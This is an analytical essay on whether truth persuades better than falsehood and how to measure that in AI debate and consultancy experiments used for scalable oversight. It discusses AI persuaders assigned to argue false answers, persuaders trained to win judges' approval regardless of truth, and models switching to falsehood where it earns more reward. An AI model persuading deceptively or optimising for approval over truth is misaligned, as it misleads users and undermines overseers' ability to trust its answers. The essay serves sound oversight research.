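# Whether truth persuades more easily than falsehood, and what that shows about procedures for reflection

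## The question and where it came from

People sometimes change their minds about a moral question after a long conversation. Suppose a man has always thought it acceptable to leave all his money to his children. He talks it over for two hours with an adviser who thinks the man owes a good part of it to strangers in greater need, and by the end he agrees. He can give reasons for his new view, and he feels surer of it than he did of the old one. But he can't easily tell whether the conversation improved his judgment. He can't look up the answer, as he could if they had been arguing about the height of a mountain. His sense of having understood something is weak evidence, because a clever adviser with a bad case could have left him with the same feeling.

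Researchers who study how people might supervise AI systems have proposed an indirect test. An adviser holds the same kind of conversation about questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the listener does not. The adviser argues for the true answer in some conversations and a false one in others, and the experimenter compares how far the listeners move. If advisers are equally persuasive either way, the conversation is only a good way to change minds, and a person's change of mind is no sign that they are now closer to being right. If advisers are more persuasive when they argue for the truth, the conversation has at least one property that a way of finding things out should have. Whether it keeps that property when the subject shifts from geography to morality is a harder question.

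Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), explain why the test has to be indirect. The procedure is most useful for questions that have no other source of truth, but on those questions nobody can check whether it gave the right answer. They therefore propose starting with questions whose answers the experimenters can check. They also require that the false answer be plausible, since otherwise the truth will win for uninteresting reasons. The advisers must know more than the listener, but the listener must be able to check something. If the advisers have seen how a coin landed and the listener has not, argument won't help the listener decide between heads and tails.

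A *reflection procedure* is any set process that a person goes through before giving a considered judgment, such as reading arguments or talking to an adviser. The *persuader* is a person or a language model (an AI system that produces text, like those behind chatbots) that argues for an answer the experimenter has assigned. The *judge* is the person or model whose belief the persuader tries to change, such as the man with the will. A *checkable question* is one whose correct answer the experimenter knows independently of the procedure. The *truth advantage* is how much more successful persuaders are when their assigned answer is true than when it is false, other things being equal.

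Two set-ups come up often. In a *consultancy*, one persuader argues for one answer and takes the judge's questions, without an opponent. In a *debate*, two persuaders argue for opposed answers in front of the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces debate to a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, and consultancy to Michael and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 as a baseline to compare debate with. Consultancy is the more familiar situation. Anyone who asks a chatbot a question, queries its answer and then decides whether to accept it is in something very like a consultancy, except that no experimenter has told the chatbot which side to take.

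### Why AI developers care

Developers often train language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model toward the outputs they prefer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) objects that this trains the model on the supervisor's immediate and superficial volition. Ideally, the model would be trained on her "extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for, roughly, what she would want if she knew more and had thought longer.

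Immediate answers fall short partly because people have biases and often lack the relevant knowledge. Whether an injury counts as malpractice, for example, may depend on details of both medicine and law. Some questions also take more reasoning than one person can do. Irving and Askell suggest that one could define the target as the answer a person would give without these limits, and they connect this with what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Nobody can remove the limits, so a developer has to use a real procedure to approximate the ideal one. Such procedures take time and money, which are wasted unless considering a question improves the resulting judgment. Irving and Askell think it could help a biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone points the bias out, but could make a judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed worse, because persuaders will supply the confirmation.

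A second reason is that in many of these schemes the persuader is itself a model in training, and it is rewarded for convincing the judge. It may have no notion of truth beyond what people say is best. The reward pushes the model toward true answers if those are easier to argue for, but otherwise makes it more convincing without making it more truthful.

### Truth's power to persuade

The idea that truth has an advantage in argument goes back at least to Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, which gives it as the first reason why the study of persuasion is useful. Aristotle says that true and just things naturally tend to prevail over their opposites, so speakers are to blame when judges decide wrongly. He thinks a trained speaker should be able to argue either side of a question, both to see the facts clearly and to answer an opponent who argues unfairly. But he adds that the facts do not support both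 sides equally well, and that what is true and what is better are "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in".

Aristotle's claim is very nearly a statement of the truth advantage, and it covers values as well as facts. It is hard to refute as it stands, because if every defeat of the truth is the speaker's fault, no defeat can count against the claim. Testing it requires holding the speaker's skill fixed and varying only whether the case is true. The modern test does this by having the same persuader argue for true answers and false ones.

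Aristotle thought truth could lose its advantage over falsehood. He compared moving a judge to anger, envy or pity to warping a carpenter's rule before using it, and he approved of courts that forbade speakers to stray from the point. He also thought it mattered what the judges had at stake. Citizens in an assembly decide about their own vital interests and can guard against irrelevant talk, while jurors decide other people's affairs and tend to listen for their own satisfaction and give in to whichever speaker pleases them. He says some audiences cannot be instructed, however exact the speaker's knowledge.

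The best-known version is John Milton's. Solomon, in *History Speaks*, describes the occasion: in 1644 Milton appealed to Parliament to reconsider a law, then a year old, that required the licensing of the press. Milton, in *The Areopagitica*, asks whether anyone ever knew Truth to lose to Falsehood "in a free and open encounter". He offers this as a rhetorical question and gives no evidence for it. His case against licensing did not need much, though. It was enough for him that truth fares better in the open than under a censor, who will pass only what people already believe. That could hold even if falsehood won half of all open encounters. (Milton did not want the field entirely open, either; Cambridge University Library describes the freedoms he argued for as partial and restricted.)

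John Stuart Mill was much less confident. In *On Liberty* (1859) he calls it "idle sentimentality" to suppose that truth has an inherent power, denied to error, to prevail against the dungeon and the stake. He thinks people are often as zealous for error as for truth, and that enough punishment will stop either from spreading. The Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, he writes, and was put down each time. He allows truth one real advantage, which is that people keep rediscovering it. A true opinion may die out several times, but eventually it reappears at a time when it escapes persecution long enough to take hold.

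Mill is writing about persecution here, though people often quote him as doubting truth's power in general. He is more hopeful about discussion. He thinks that ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge a matter that is not self-evident, yet that wrong opinions "gradually yield to fact and argument", provided that somebody presents the facts and arguments. So he believes truth has an advantage, but a slow one that depends on people hearing the other side. He also says that in mathematics all the argument is on one side, whereas in morals, politics and religion the truth depends on a balance between two sets of conflicting reasons, and defending an opinion is mostly a matter of dispelling the appearances that favour a rival one. This distinction matters for any attempt to reason from checkable questions to moral ones, because a persuader with a false theorem starts from a worse position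 than one with a false moral view.

AI researchers and people in neighbouring fields now tend to discuss this question in terms taken from the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. His essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017) answered two writers who had concluded, after the Brexit vote and the election of Donald Trump, that facts and logic do not persuade, and who recommended storytelling or emotional appeal instead. Alexander argued that those methods work equally well for anybody. A health institute can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man whose cancer came from asbestos. He assumes that if the film-makers are equally good, the films will be equally convincing whatever the facts are. He calls such methods *symmetric weapons*, and says a side that relies on them can at best "win by coincidence". He calls logical debate an *asymmetric weapon*,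 meaning one that works better for the good side than for the bad.

Alexander hedged this more than people who borrow the phrase usually do. He says the advantage holds in ideal conditions, where everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and that such conditions may never occur in real life. Even the minimum standards that *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* sets for a debate that could be productive are demanding. Two people must both have chosen to talk, respect each other, admit that they may be wrong, and stick to the subject, with no audience cheering them on. Even then, he expects the gains to be small and slow. He calls truth "a weak signal" and hopes that a slight edge, repeated over many people and many years, will add up.

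Alexander's claim that logic, done right, can prove only true things holds only when the premises are true. A judge who accepts a false premise can follow a valid argument to a false conclusion. Alexander also treats the good side and the side that is right as the same side, which assumes the point in dispute when the argument is about values. And an asymmetry need not favour the truth. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* records a warning from Davis Kingsley that some methods favour the bad side, and in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019) Alexander wondered whether rational debate inherently leads people astray on some issues. A wiki page, *Asymmetric institution*, extends the idea to institutions such as betting, which over time moves money to people with more accurate beliefs. It also cautions that beliefs do not simply grow more accurate the longer a person reasons, so adding more reflection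 may not improve judgments.

### What it means to track the truth

A procedure can deliver a true belief by luck, so it helps to have a way of saying that the belief was no accident. Robert Nozick supplied one in a 1981 book, *Philosophical Explanations*. In the abridged version, Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, asks what must hold of a person S, besides S having a true belief that p, for S to know that p. He gives two conditions, where the arrow means "if this were so, that would be so":

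- not-p → S does not believe that p
- p → S believes that p

When both hold, the belief *tracks* the truth. The arrow covers only situations close to the actual one. If I believe that there is a barn in front of me, it matters whether the district is full of papier-mâché barns, because then I would have believed the same thing had this one been a fake. What I would believe in a world run by demons does not matter. The first condition is now called sensitivity, and Becker and Black, in *The resilience of sensitivity*, find earlier forms of it in Fred Dretske (1971) and Alvin Goldman (1976).

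The second condition requires more than that p is true and S believes it. Nozick gives the example of a man floating in a tank, whose brain the operators stimulate so that he believes he is floating in a tank. His belief is true, and it passes the first condition because he would not believe he was in the tank if he were not. But it fails the second condition. The operators could have given him any belief they liked, so he could easily have been in the tank and not believed it.

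The tank illustrates the worry about a very skilled persuader. If the adviser could have talked the man into any view about his will, then the man's new view depends on what the adviser chose to argue and not on what is right, even if the view happens to be right. A reflection procedure is *truth-tracking* if its outcome would have been different had the truth been different. Experimenters can't test this directly, because they can't change a fact, such as the height of a mountain, to see whether the judge's belief follows. The closest they can come is to use many questions, vary which answer the persuader defends, and see whether the truth affects the result beyond the effect of which answer the persuader was assigned.

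A truth advantage is therefore evidence that the truth has some influence on what judges conclude, but it isn't enough to make their conclusions track the truth. Suppose that persuaders convince seven judges in ten when they argue for the truth and five in ten when they argue for a falsehood. If every persuader argues for a falsehood, half of the judges will still be deceived. How well the whole procedure tracks the truth also depends on who chooses the answers that persuaders argue for.

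### True conclusions and truthful means

A persuader's conclusion may be true or false, and so may the claims made in support of it. Discussions of this subject often fail to separate the two. Plato already described a case where they differ. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* recounts it, Socrates in the *Theaetetus* considers a lawyer who uses sophistry to convince a jury of something that happens to be true. The jurors do not have knowledge, because their belief is not well enough grounded.

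True statements can also mislead. Alexander's essay mentions tobacco companies that paid for accurate research into causes of disease other than smoking, so that people would focus on those instead. Even if every finding was correct, the public would still get a false impression of cigarettes. Using true statements to create a false impression is called *paltering*, and a fact-checker who checked each statement separately would find nothing to correct.

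The truth advantage is about conclusions, not the arguments used to reach them. A persuader assigned the true answer may still lie, and one assigned a false answer may get a long way without stating anything false. So requiring persuaders to state only facts does not guarantee that judges will end up believing the truth. If true answers win more often, it also does not follow that judges accepted them for good reasons. Mill thought this mattered a great deal, because he considered a true opinion held as a prejudice, proof against argument, to be just one more superstition. It also matters in practice. If the adviser won the man over with an invented figure about what his money could do abroad, the man may now have the right view about his will, but the next adviser with an invented figure can talk him out of it.

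## Measuring an advantage for truth

Suppose an experimenter runs two hundred conversations in which a persuader tries to convince a judge of one of two possible answers to a question. The persuader argues for the true answer in a hundred of them and for the false answer in the other hundred. The experimenter records what each judge believed before and after. Truth's advantage can reasonably be calculated from these records in more than one way, and different methods can lead to different conclusions about whether truth or falsehood persuades more easily.

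### Three ways of counting

The most direct measure compares how often judges accept the persuader's answer when it is true with how often they accept it when it is false. If they accept 80 of 100 true answers and 60 of 100 false ones, the truth advantage is 20 percentage points. Medical statisticians rate diagnostic tests with the same calculation. They subtract the share of healthy people who test positive from the share of sick people who do, and call the result Youden's J. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend J for choosing between language models that grade other models' work. In persuasion, the attempt to persuade is the test, and the judge's acceptance is a positive result. J is zero for a judge who accepts everything, accepts nothing or tosses a coin.

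Other researchers compare how often answers change from wrong to right with how often they change from right to wrong. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) does this for panels of three copies of one language model, which answered exam questions separately and then discussed them without being assigned sides. One panel began with the right majority answer on 152 of 200 questions. Discussion corrected 5 of its 48 wrong answers and changed 6 of its 152 right answers to wrong ones. Wrong answers were therefore more than twice as likely to change to right as right answers were to change to wrong, but accuracy still fell from 76.0% to 75.5% because the panel began with about three times as many right answers as wrong ones.

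Counting only one kind of change can also mislead. Li and colleagues calculated that, across 6,925 such discussions, keeping every panel's first answer would have prevented 251 losses but also 804 corrections.

Final accuracy is the share of judges who are right at the end. It depends on how often the persuader argues for the truth. Call that share q, and let t and f be the rates at which judges accept true and false answers. A judge who hears the truth is right if he accepts it, and a judge who hears a falsehood is right if he doesn't, so

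accuracy = q × t + (1 − q) × (1 − f).

With t at 80% and f at 60%, accuracy is 60% if the persuader argues for the truth half the time, 76% if it does so nine times in ten, and 40% if it never does, even though the judges are equally discerning in all three cases. Accuracy carries the same information as the truth advantage only when q is one half, because the formula then reduces to (1 + t − f)/2.

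The first two measures coincide when the adviser always disputes the judge's initial answer, because persuading the judge of a true answer then always corrects an error, and persuading the judge of a false one always replaces a correct answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which advisers did this on the last question. They persuaded judges 76% of the time with true answers and 82% with false ones, and judges' accuracy fell from 51% to 47%.

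The results of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) look good or bad depending on the measure. The researchers gave 192 people four hard two-answer questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and let them question GPT-3.5. The model had answered the questions beforehand and got three of each person's four right. People moved toward the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, but they moved further when it was right. The odds they gave it rose by a factor of about 4.5 on a typical right answer and 2.2 on a typical wrong one. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by believing the model every time.

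Some of the difference between 4.5 and 2.2 may not reflect the participants' discernment. Nobody had told the model which side to take, and it sometimes changed its answer. Participants got 72 questions right when the model's earlier answer had been wrong, but in 20 of those conversations the model had switched to the right answer.

### A judge who believes everything

If accuracy were all that mattered, Recchia's participants should have deferred instead of thinking for themselves. Sudhir and colleagues describe an extreme version of this, an imaginary procedure they call OpenTrust, in which the persuader chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it completely. The judge is then right exactly as often as the persuader chooses the truth. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, choose its side on a sample of school maths problems, it argued for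 the correct answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore beat most procedures in which a weak judge tries to reason independently, although it contains no check on the persuader. If the persuader began to choose false answers, accuracy would drop to zero and the judge would not notice.

Something similar happens with real models. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied *open consultancy*, in which the consultant picks the answer it argues for. Their consultant picked correctly on 88% of questions about a text that the judge could not see, 84% of questions without such a text, and 71% of questions with images. The judges, mostly weaker models, did well overall because the consultant was usually right, but they found it equally convincing when it had picked wrongly.

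Accuracy is still the right measure if you want an answer today and know that your adviser has a good record. But it is a poor test of a procedure because it combines the adviser's record with the effect of the conversation. The man deciding about his will doesn't know how often his adviser is right about moral questions, so he can't rely on that record. He needs to know whether the conversation itself would persuade him of a true answer more easily than a false one.

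The same problem arises whenever one kind of case is much more common than the other. In an example from Collot and colleagues, 8.3% of a thousand model outputs break a rule. One grader catches 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the acceptable outputs, while another catches 57% and wrongly flags 8%. The second is more accurate, at 90% against 85%, but a grader that passed every output without reading it would beat both, at nearly 92%. The first grader has the higher J, at 0.61 against 0.49.

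Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoided plain accuracy because judges who hear only one side tend to agree with it. They used macro-F1, which averages a score for right answers and a score for wrong ones. Collot and colleagues object that macro-F1 also shifts with the mix of cases, and in their example using it leads to the same choice of grader as using accuracy. Reporting the two error rates separately is safer, and Elasky and colleagues did this too. For the three pairs of models where adding a critic helped, judges endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected right answers about as often as before.

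An experimenter can assign sides evenly instead of letting the persuader choose which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues suspect that when consultants choose, the questions they get wrong are harder than average, and that judges do badly on them partly for that reason. Assigning sides evenly removes this bias, but it also makes it hard to compare the accuracy of different procedures. In half of consultancies the judge then hears only the wrong side, while a judge in a debate always hears both, so it is not surprising if judges are more accurate in debates.

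### The agent score difference

Sudhir and colleagues propose asking instead how much better a persuader does, within one procedure, by arguing for the truth. They imagine that it earns a score equal to the logarithm of the probability the judge finally gives to its answer. The *agent score difference*, or ASD, is what it would gain by being on the right side:

ASD = log p(true answer, when argued for) − log p(false answer, when argued for).

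If a judge gives the true answer 0.8 after hearing the case for it, and gives the false answer 0.6 after hearing the case for that one, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms.

These two probabilities add up to 1.4 because they come from different conversations. When the persuader argued for the truth, the judge gave 0.8 to the true answer and 0.2 to the false one. When the persuader argued for the falsehood, the judge gave 0.6 to the false answer and 0.4 to the true one. The ASD uses the probability of the answer the persuader argued for in each conversation. The judge in OpenTrust has probabilities of 1 and 1, so his ASD is zero, however accurate he is.

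The two probabilities do sum to one if the judge hears the same thing in both cases. This happens in a debate between two copies of the same model that make their arguments simultaneously, because the judge hears both arguments whichever copy the experimenter is scoring. It also happens if the judge hears nothing, in which case the ASD is the log of the odds he already gave to the true answer. A positive ASD may therefore reflect only the judge's starting beliefs, so measuring what the persuader added requires correcting for them.

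In a small accompanying experiment, Sudhir and colleagues took 100 school maths problems and had a model write a plausible wrong answer to each. The five persuader set-ups were two Claude models, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The judge was always GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and had no calculator. The experiment covered four versions each of debate and consultancy, which differed in length and speaking order. The researchers compared these with a single one-sided argument that the judge could not question and with no advice at all.

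These results use Brier scores instead of the logarithms. Brier scores use squared errors and cannot become infinite. By the paper's formula, the score is then twice the difference between the two probabilities.

| Procedure | Published score | Difference between the two probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.366 to 1.423 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| No advice | 1.235 | 0.62 |
| One-sided argument | 1.229 | 0.61 |
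| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.283 to 0.367 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

The judge was already good at these problems. A difference of 0.62 without advice means that it gave the true answer an average probability of 0.81. Debate increased the difference a little, a one-sided argument added nothing, and consultancy removed most of it. Comparing plain accuracy with and without advice would have been unfair wherever the persuader had information that the judge lacked, but the ASD allows the comparison. Here it shows that a conversation can leave the judge giving the true answer less probability than it would with no advice.

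Sudhir and colleagues attribute the drop under consultancy to the back-and-forth, which they think made the judge easier to manipulate. They may be right, but the consultants also had a different prompt, which told them that neither their answer nor their arguments had to be correct. The experiment used only one judge model, one kind of easy problem and a hundred questions, so the large drop under consultancy deserves more weight than debate's small lead over no advice.

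### What one change of mind is worth

The man with the will can look back on only one conversation, not two hundred, and it changed his mind. How much should that count for?

The persuader in the earlier example succeeds with 80% of truths and 60% of falsehoods. If its answer is equally likely to be true or false, 140 of the two hundred judges are persuaded, and 80 of those 140 have accepted a truth. A judge who knows only that he was persuaded should therefore give the answer a probability of 80/140, or 57%, of being true. Of the 60 judges who are not persuaded, 20 have rejected a truth, so a judge who was not persuaded should give the answer a probability of 33%.

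The general rule is Bayes's theorem in odds form. Being persuaded multiplies the odds that the answer is true by t/f, here 0.8/0.6 = 4/3, which turns even odds into 4 to 3. Staying unpersuaded multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f), here 0.2/0.4 = 1/2. The judge learns more from a failure than from a success, because this persuader usually succeeds whether the answer it argues for is true or false.

The multiplier is the same for other starting odds. If the persuader argues for the truth nine times in ten, the odds that its answer is true rise from 9:1 to 12:1 when the judge is persuaded, and the probability rises from 90% to about 92%. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the persuader's record. If the persuader argues for the truth only one time in five, a persuaded judge should give its answer a 25% chance of being true.

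This calculation uses only the fact that the judge gave in, but a judge who can check part of the argument himself has more evidence than that.

The multiplier 4/3 is also the exponential of the ASD in the earlier example, since e raised to the power (log 0.8 − log 0.6) is 0.8/0.6. This holds only if the probabilities in the ASD are success rates. In an actual experiment they are a judge's degrees of belief, and a judge being 80% confident doesn't mean that eight in ten judges would be persuaded.

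The equality also fails when we average over questions. Suppose judges accept 90% of both truths and falsehoods on one question, and 70% of truths and 30% of falsehoods on another. The average rates are again 80% and 60%, so a judge who doesn't know which kind of question he faces should still multiply his odds by 4/3. But the ASDs are 0 and 0.85, which average 0.42, and the exponential of that average is 1.53, which is too high. In other cases the average ASD gives too low a figure.

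The published scores from the maths experiment can't be converted into multipliers, because the difference between two probabilities doesn't determine their ratio. A difference of 0.16 could come from 0.96 and 0.80, which gives a multiplier of 1.2, or from 0.20 and 0.04, which gives 5. For the same reason, a larger truth advantage doesn't always provide better evidence. Suppose one procedure persuades judges of 90% of truths and 60% of falsehoods, and another persuades them of 30% and 10%. The first has the larger advantage, 30 points to 20, but being persuaded multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1.5 under the first and by 3 under the second.

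A procedure can therefore have a real and repeatable truth advantage even though any single change of mind under it is weak evidence. Making persuaders better at arguing for the truth would hardly strengthen that evidence. If the persuader in the main example always succeeded with a true answer, a change of mind would multiply the odds by 1.67 instead of 1.33. For a change of mind to be strong evidence, judges have to become harder to fool. If truths still succeeded 80% of the time but falsehoods succeeded only 4% of the time, a change of mind would multiply the odds by 20.

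*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* sets its standard in this way, with separate limits on the two kinds of error. A review procedure meets the standard if it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, and accepts a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by at least (1 − γ)/δ. The limit on false claims holds for each claim and for any strategy the model uses, so a low average error rate cannot make up for a high rate on some claims. To meet the standard, someone must supply checks with a known chance of exposing an error. Each further check also gives a true claim another chance to be rejected, if the model answers badly or the person makes a mistake.

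Repetition can also strengthen weak evidence. Eight independent successes in a row, each multiplying the odds by 4/3, would together multiply them by about 10. But hearing the same argument from eight advisers is closer to hearing it once, because those successes wouldn't be independent.

A small advantage may matter more when a developer uses the judge's verdicts to train the persuader. Sudhir and colleagues model a persuader that chooses its side according to the reward. If it follows the reward loosely, an ASD of 0.29 might lead it to choose the truth 57% of the time. If it always takes the side with the higher reward, any positive ASD is enough to make it argue for the truth every time. But the same persuader would always argue for the falsehood on questions where falsehood earned the higher reward, and the average ASD can be positive even when there are many such questions. Sudhir and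 colleagues therefore suggest that future experiments measure the worst ASD a procedure produces, as well as the average.

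## Allowing for what people believed beforehand

Suppose a persuader is told to argue for the true answer half the time and the false answer the other half, but he writes nothing, so the judges answer as they would have anyway. If they are right 70% of the time without help, they will agree with 70% of his true answers and 30% of his false ones. If we count only acceptances, he has a truth advantage of 40 percentage points.

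The silent persuader does well because true answers are often more plausible to begin with. A judge may half remember the right answer, or find that it fits better with what he knows. His *starting belief*, meaning his answer and his confidence in it before anyone tries to persuade him, then leans toward the truth.

Starting beliefs also distort the comparison, usually by making truth look less persuasive than it is. *Headroom* is how far a belief can move in one direction before it reaches the end of the scale. If 95% of people already know that the Amazon is the longest river in South America, even the best argument for the Amazon can add only 5 percentage points, while an argument for another river could take away 95. A persuader may then look better at deceiving people than at informing them because almost everyone already knew the answer.

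Correcting for plausibility is easy if the experimenter knows how often judges are right when they answer alone. Call that rate b, and let t and f again be the rates at which judges accept true and false answers. Arguing for the truth raises acceptance from b to t, and arguing for a falsehood raises it from 1 − b to f. The difference between these two shifts is

(t − b) − (f − (1 − b)) = (t − f) − (2b − 1).

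The correction therefore subtracts 2b − 1, the score the silent persuader would have received. If the persuader argues for each side equally often, the corrected advantage equals twice the change in accuracy compared with answering alone. So truth has an edge, by this measure, only if judges are more accurate with a persuader than without one.

### A quiz with paid persuaders

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,242 people in the United States. Some took a ten-question quiz while another participant tried to steer their answers by live chat, others took it while chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 took it alone. Each question had two options, and a random draw decided whether the persuader should argue for the right or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might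 be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive humans won bonuses worth twice the basic fee.

The quiz drew on three sets of 18 questions. The trivia questions were statements to mark true or false. The "illusion" questions paired the right answer with an invented one. For example, quiz-takers had to say whether the Incan civilisation or the fictitious Shiamesh civilisation lacked a written language. The forecasting questions were about events two weeks ahead, such as whether New York would be warmer than on the day of the quiz.

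Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. The figures for human persuaders were 85.1% and 35.4%. Before allowing for what quiz takers already believed, the truth advantage is 43 points for Claude and 50 for humans.

But suppose that people answering alone are right 71.5% of the time. Then Claude's arguments for the truth raised acceptance from 71.5% to 88.6%, and its arguments for falsehoods raised it from 28.5% to 45.7%. Both shifts are about 17 points, so the 43-point gap in final acceptance would be due to what people believed beforehand.

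The people who answered alone were right 70.2% of the time across all three kinds of question. This figure shouldn't go straight into the sum, where it would leave truth ahead by 2.5 points, because that would mix accuracy with compliance. Persuaders didn't know how the forecasts would turn out, so the researchers gave them the trend over the previous two weeks and counted agreement with it as accepting the "true" answer. Four of the 18 trends did not continue, so anyone Claude persuaded to follow one of those four had complied with truthful persuasion but still got the question wrong.

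Accuracy avoids the problem, because it scores everybody against what actually happened. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to people answering alone.

| Persuader | Questions | Right when alone | Change when arguing for the truth | Change when arguing for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | All three kinds | 70.2% | +12.2 | −15.1 |
| Humans | All three kinds | 70.2% | +7.8 | −7.8 |
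| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Trivia and illusion only | not stated | about +14 | about −19 |
| Humans | Trivia and illusion only | not stated | about +8 | about −9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | All three kinds, without the 12 easiest | not stated | +15.3 | −10.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Trivia, illusion, conspiracy and finance | 75.3% | +8.3 | −17.5 |

Human persuaders moved people equally far toward truths and toward falsehoods. Claude moved them 2.9 points further toward falsehoods, but the published spreads imply a standard error of a little over three points on that difference, so it could easily be chance. Nearly all of the large raw gaps came from what people would have answered anyway.

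The corrected result is fragile, as the row without the 12 easiest questions shows. Schoenegger and colleagues had planned in advance to repeat the analysis without questions that fewer than 10% or more than 90% of people got right alone. This removed 12 questions, all of them easy. (The quiz included one on whether the first person to land on the Moon was Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong.) Without those 12, Claude's corrected result changed from 2.9 points in favour of falsehood to 4.4 in favour of truth, while its raw gap shrank from 43 points to 35. Easy questions increase the raw gap because most people accept the true answer unprompted, but they reduce the corrected one because few people are left to persuade of the truth.

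A later follow-up paired 374 new quiz takers with DeepSeek-V3, while 185 answered alone. Questions about finance and conspiracy theories replaced the forecasts. DeepSeek's falsehoods lowered accuracy by more than twice as much as its truths raised it. The researchers suggest that deception may look stronger throughout because people answering alone were already highly accurate. In this follow-up their accuracy was even higher, at 75.3%, so truths could raise it by at most 24.7 points, while falsehoods could lower it by up to 75.3.

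Starting beliefs do less to explain how acceptance changed during the quiz. The researchers drew the questions at random, so the answers offered later should have been no less plausible than those offered earlier. Yet acceptance of Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each further question, while acceptance of its right answers hardly changed. DeepSeek's results followed the same pattern, but acceptance of human persuaders' answers stayed flat, whether the answers were right or wrong. For Claude, the gap in acceptance between true and false answers widened by about 10 points over the ten questions. The average over the whole quiz may therefore combine an early advantage for falsehood with a later advantage for truth.

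Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that people learned to discount the models. After a quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident of a right answer while Claude argued against it, acceptance of Claude's answers fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Some of that drop may only reflect who these people were, since anyone who knows enough to resist once will probably resist again. The researchers also found the models' style more repetitive than humans', but boredom alone should have made people resist true answers as well.

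### Controls and what they leave open

A group that answers alone gives a direct measure of b, but its members should differ from the other judges only in having no persuader. In the quiz, people answering alone could move on after 20 seconds, while those with a persuader had to stay on each question for two minutes. If the extra time alone would have made people more accurate, then 70.2% is too low a value for b, and each point of that error overstates truth's corrected advantage by two points. A fair comparison is easier to arrange when the judge is a language model, as in the experiment on maths problems, because the experimenter can put the same question to the same judge with and without a persuader.

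Measuring people's beliefs before and after the conversation can replace the separate group if those beliefs would not have changed otherwise. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) relies on earlier experiments in which people who talked to an AI about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs. Those experiments are reasonable evidence that beliefs don't change by themselves within the hour, but weaker evidence about what people would conclude if they spent the time thinking about the question on their own.

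An experimenter can also use people's stated confidence to estimate how many would have switched anyway. Jones and colleagues use a baseline in which the chance of switching is (1 − c)/2, where c is confidence on a scale from 0 (a pure guess) to 1 (certainty). Someone who is guessing therefore switches half the time, and someone who is certain never switches. Comparing actual switching with this baseline shows whether persuaders had any effect. But the baseline is the same whether a judge starts out right or wrong, so it doesn't allow for second thoughts that tend toward the truth. It also depends on how people use the scale. The people who took the first quiz alone gave an average confidence of 66.5%. If they had used zero to mean a pure guess and had judged themselves accurately, they would have been right 83% of the time instead of 70%. Either they were overconfident or many of them used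 50% to mean a guess.

Headroom is less of a problem if the experimenter studies only undecided people, because their beliefs can move equally far in either direction. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* does this by asking participants to name a theory they find uncertain. The restriction also avoids comparing committed believers with committed sceptics, who differ in many other ways. But the results then apply only to the undecided. People may be undecided because they know little about the subject, which also makes them bad at spotting false claims about it. A study of such people could miss an advantage for truth that would appear among better-informed people.

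Balancing the sample keeps people with firm views in it. If half the judges start out right and half wrong, b is one half and the silent persuader's advantage is zero. The two halves may still differ in their confidence and in their reasons for believing what they do, so it helps to match them on confidence and report their results separately. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an experiment on claims about COVID-19, debate improved on consultancy by about 15% among judges who began with mainstream beliefs and about 5% among those who began as sceptics, so a sample with more sceptics would have shown a smaller average improvement.

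Another option is to count only the conversations in which the persuader and the judge start out disagreeing, because a persuader can achieve little when the judge already agrees. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, on questions that people had answered with about 87% confidence, advisers who disagreed moved them by 53 points on average, and advisers who agreed moved them by −8 points. People already that confident had hardly any room to become more so.

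Counting only the people who disagreed beforehand can create an apparent advantage for truth, though. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people know the answer to a question and the other 60 guess, half of them correctly, so that 70 are right and 30 are wrong. Whichever side a persuader argues for, he wins over a third of the guessers who disagree with him and none of the people who know. When he argues for the truth, he corrects 10 of the 30 who were wrong, or 33%. When he argues for the falsehood, he misleads 10 of the 70 who were right, or 14%. Truth seems more than twice as persuasive, even though his arguments worked equally well for both sides. The difference comes entirely from the 40 people who already knew the answer, and it would disappear if nobody had known it.

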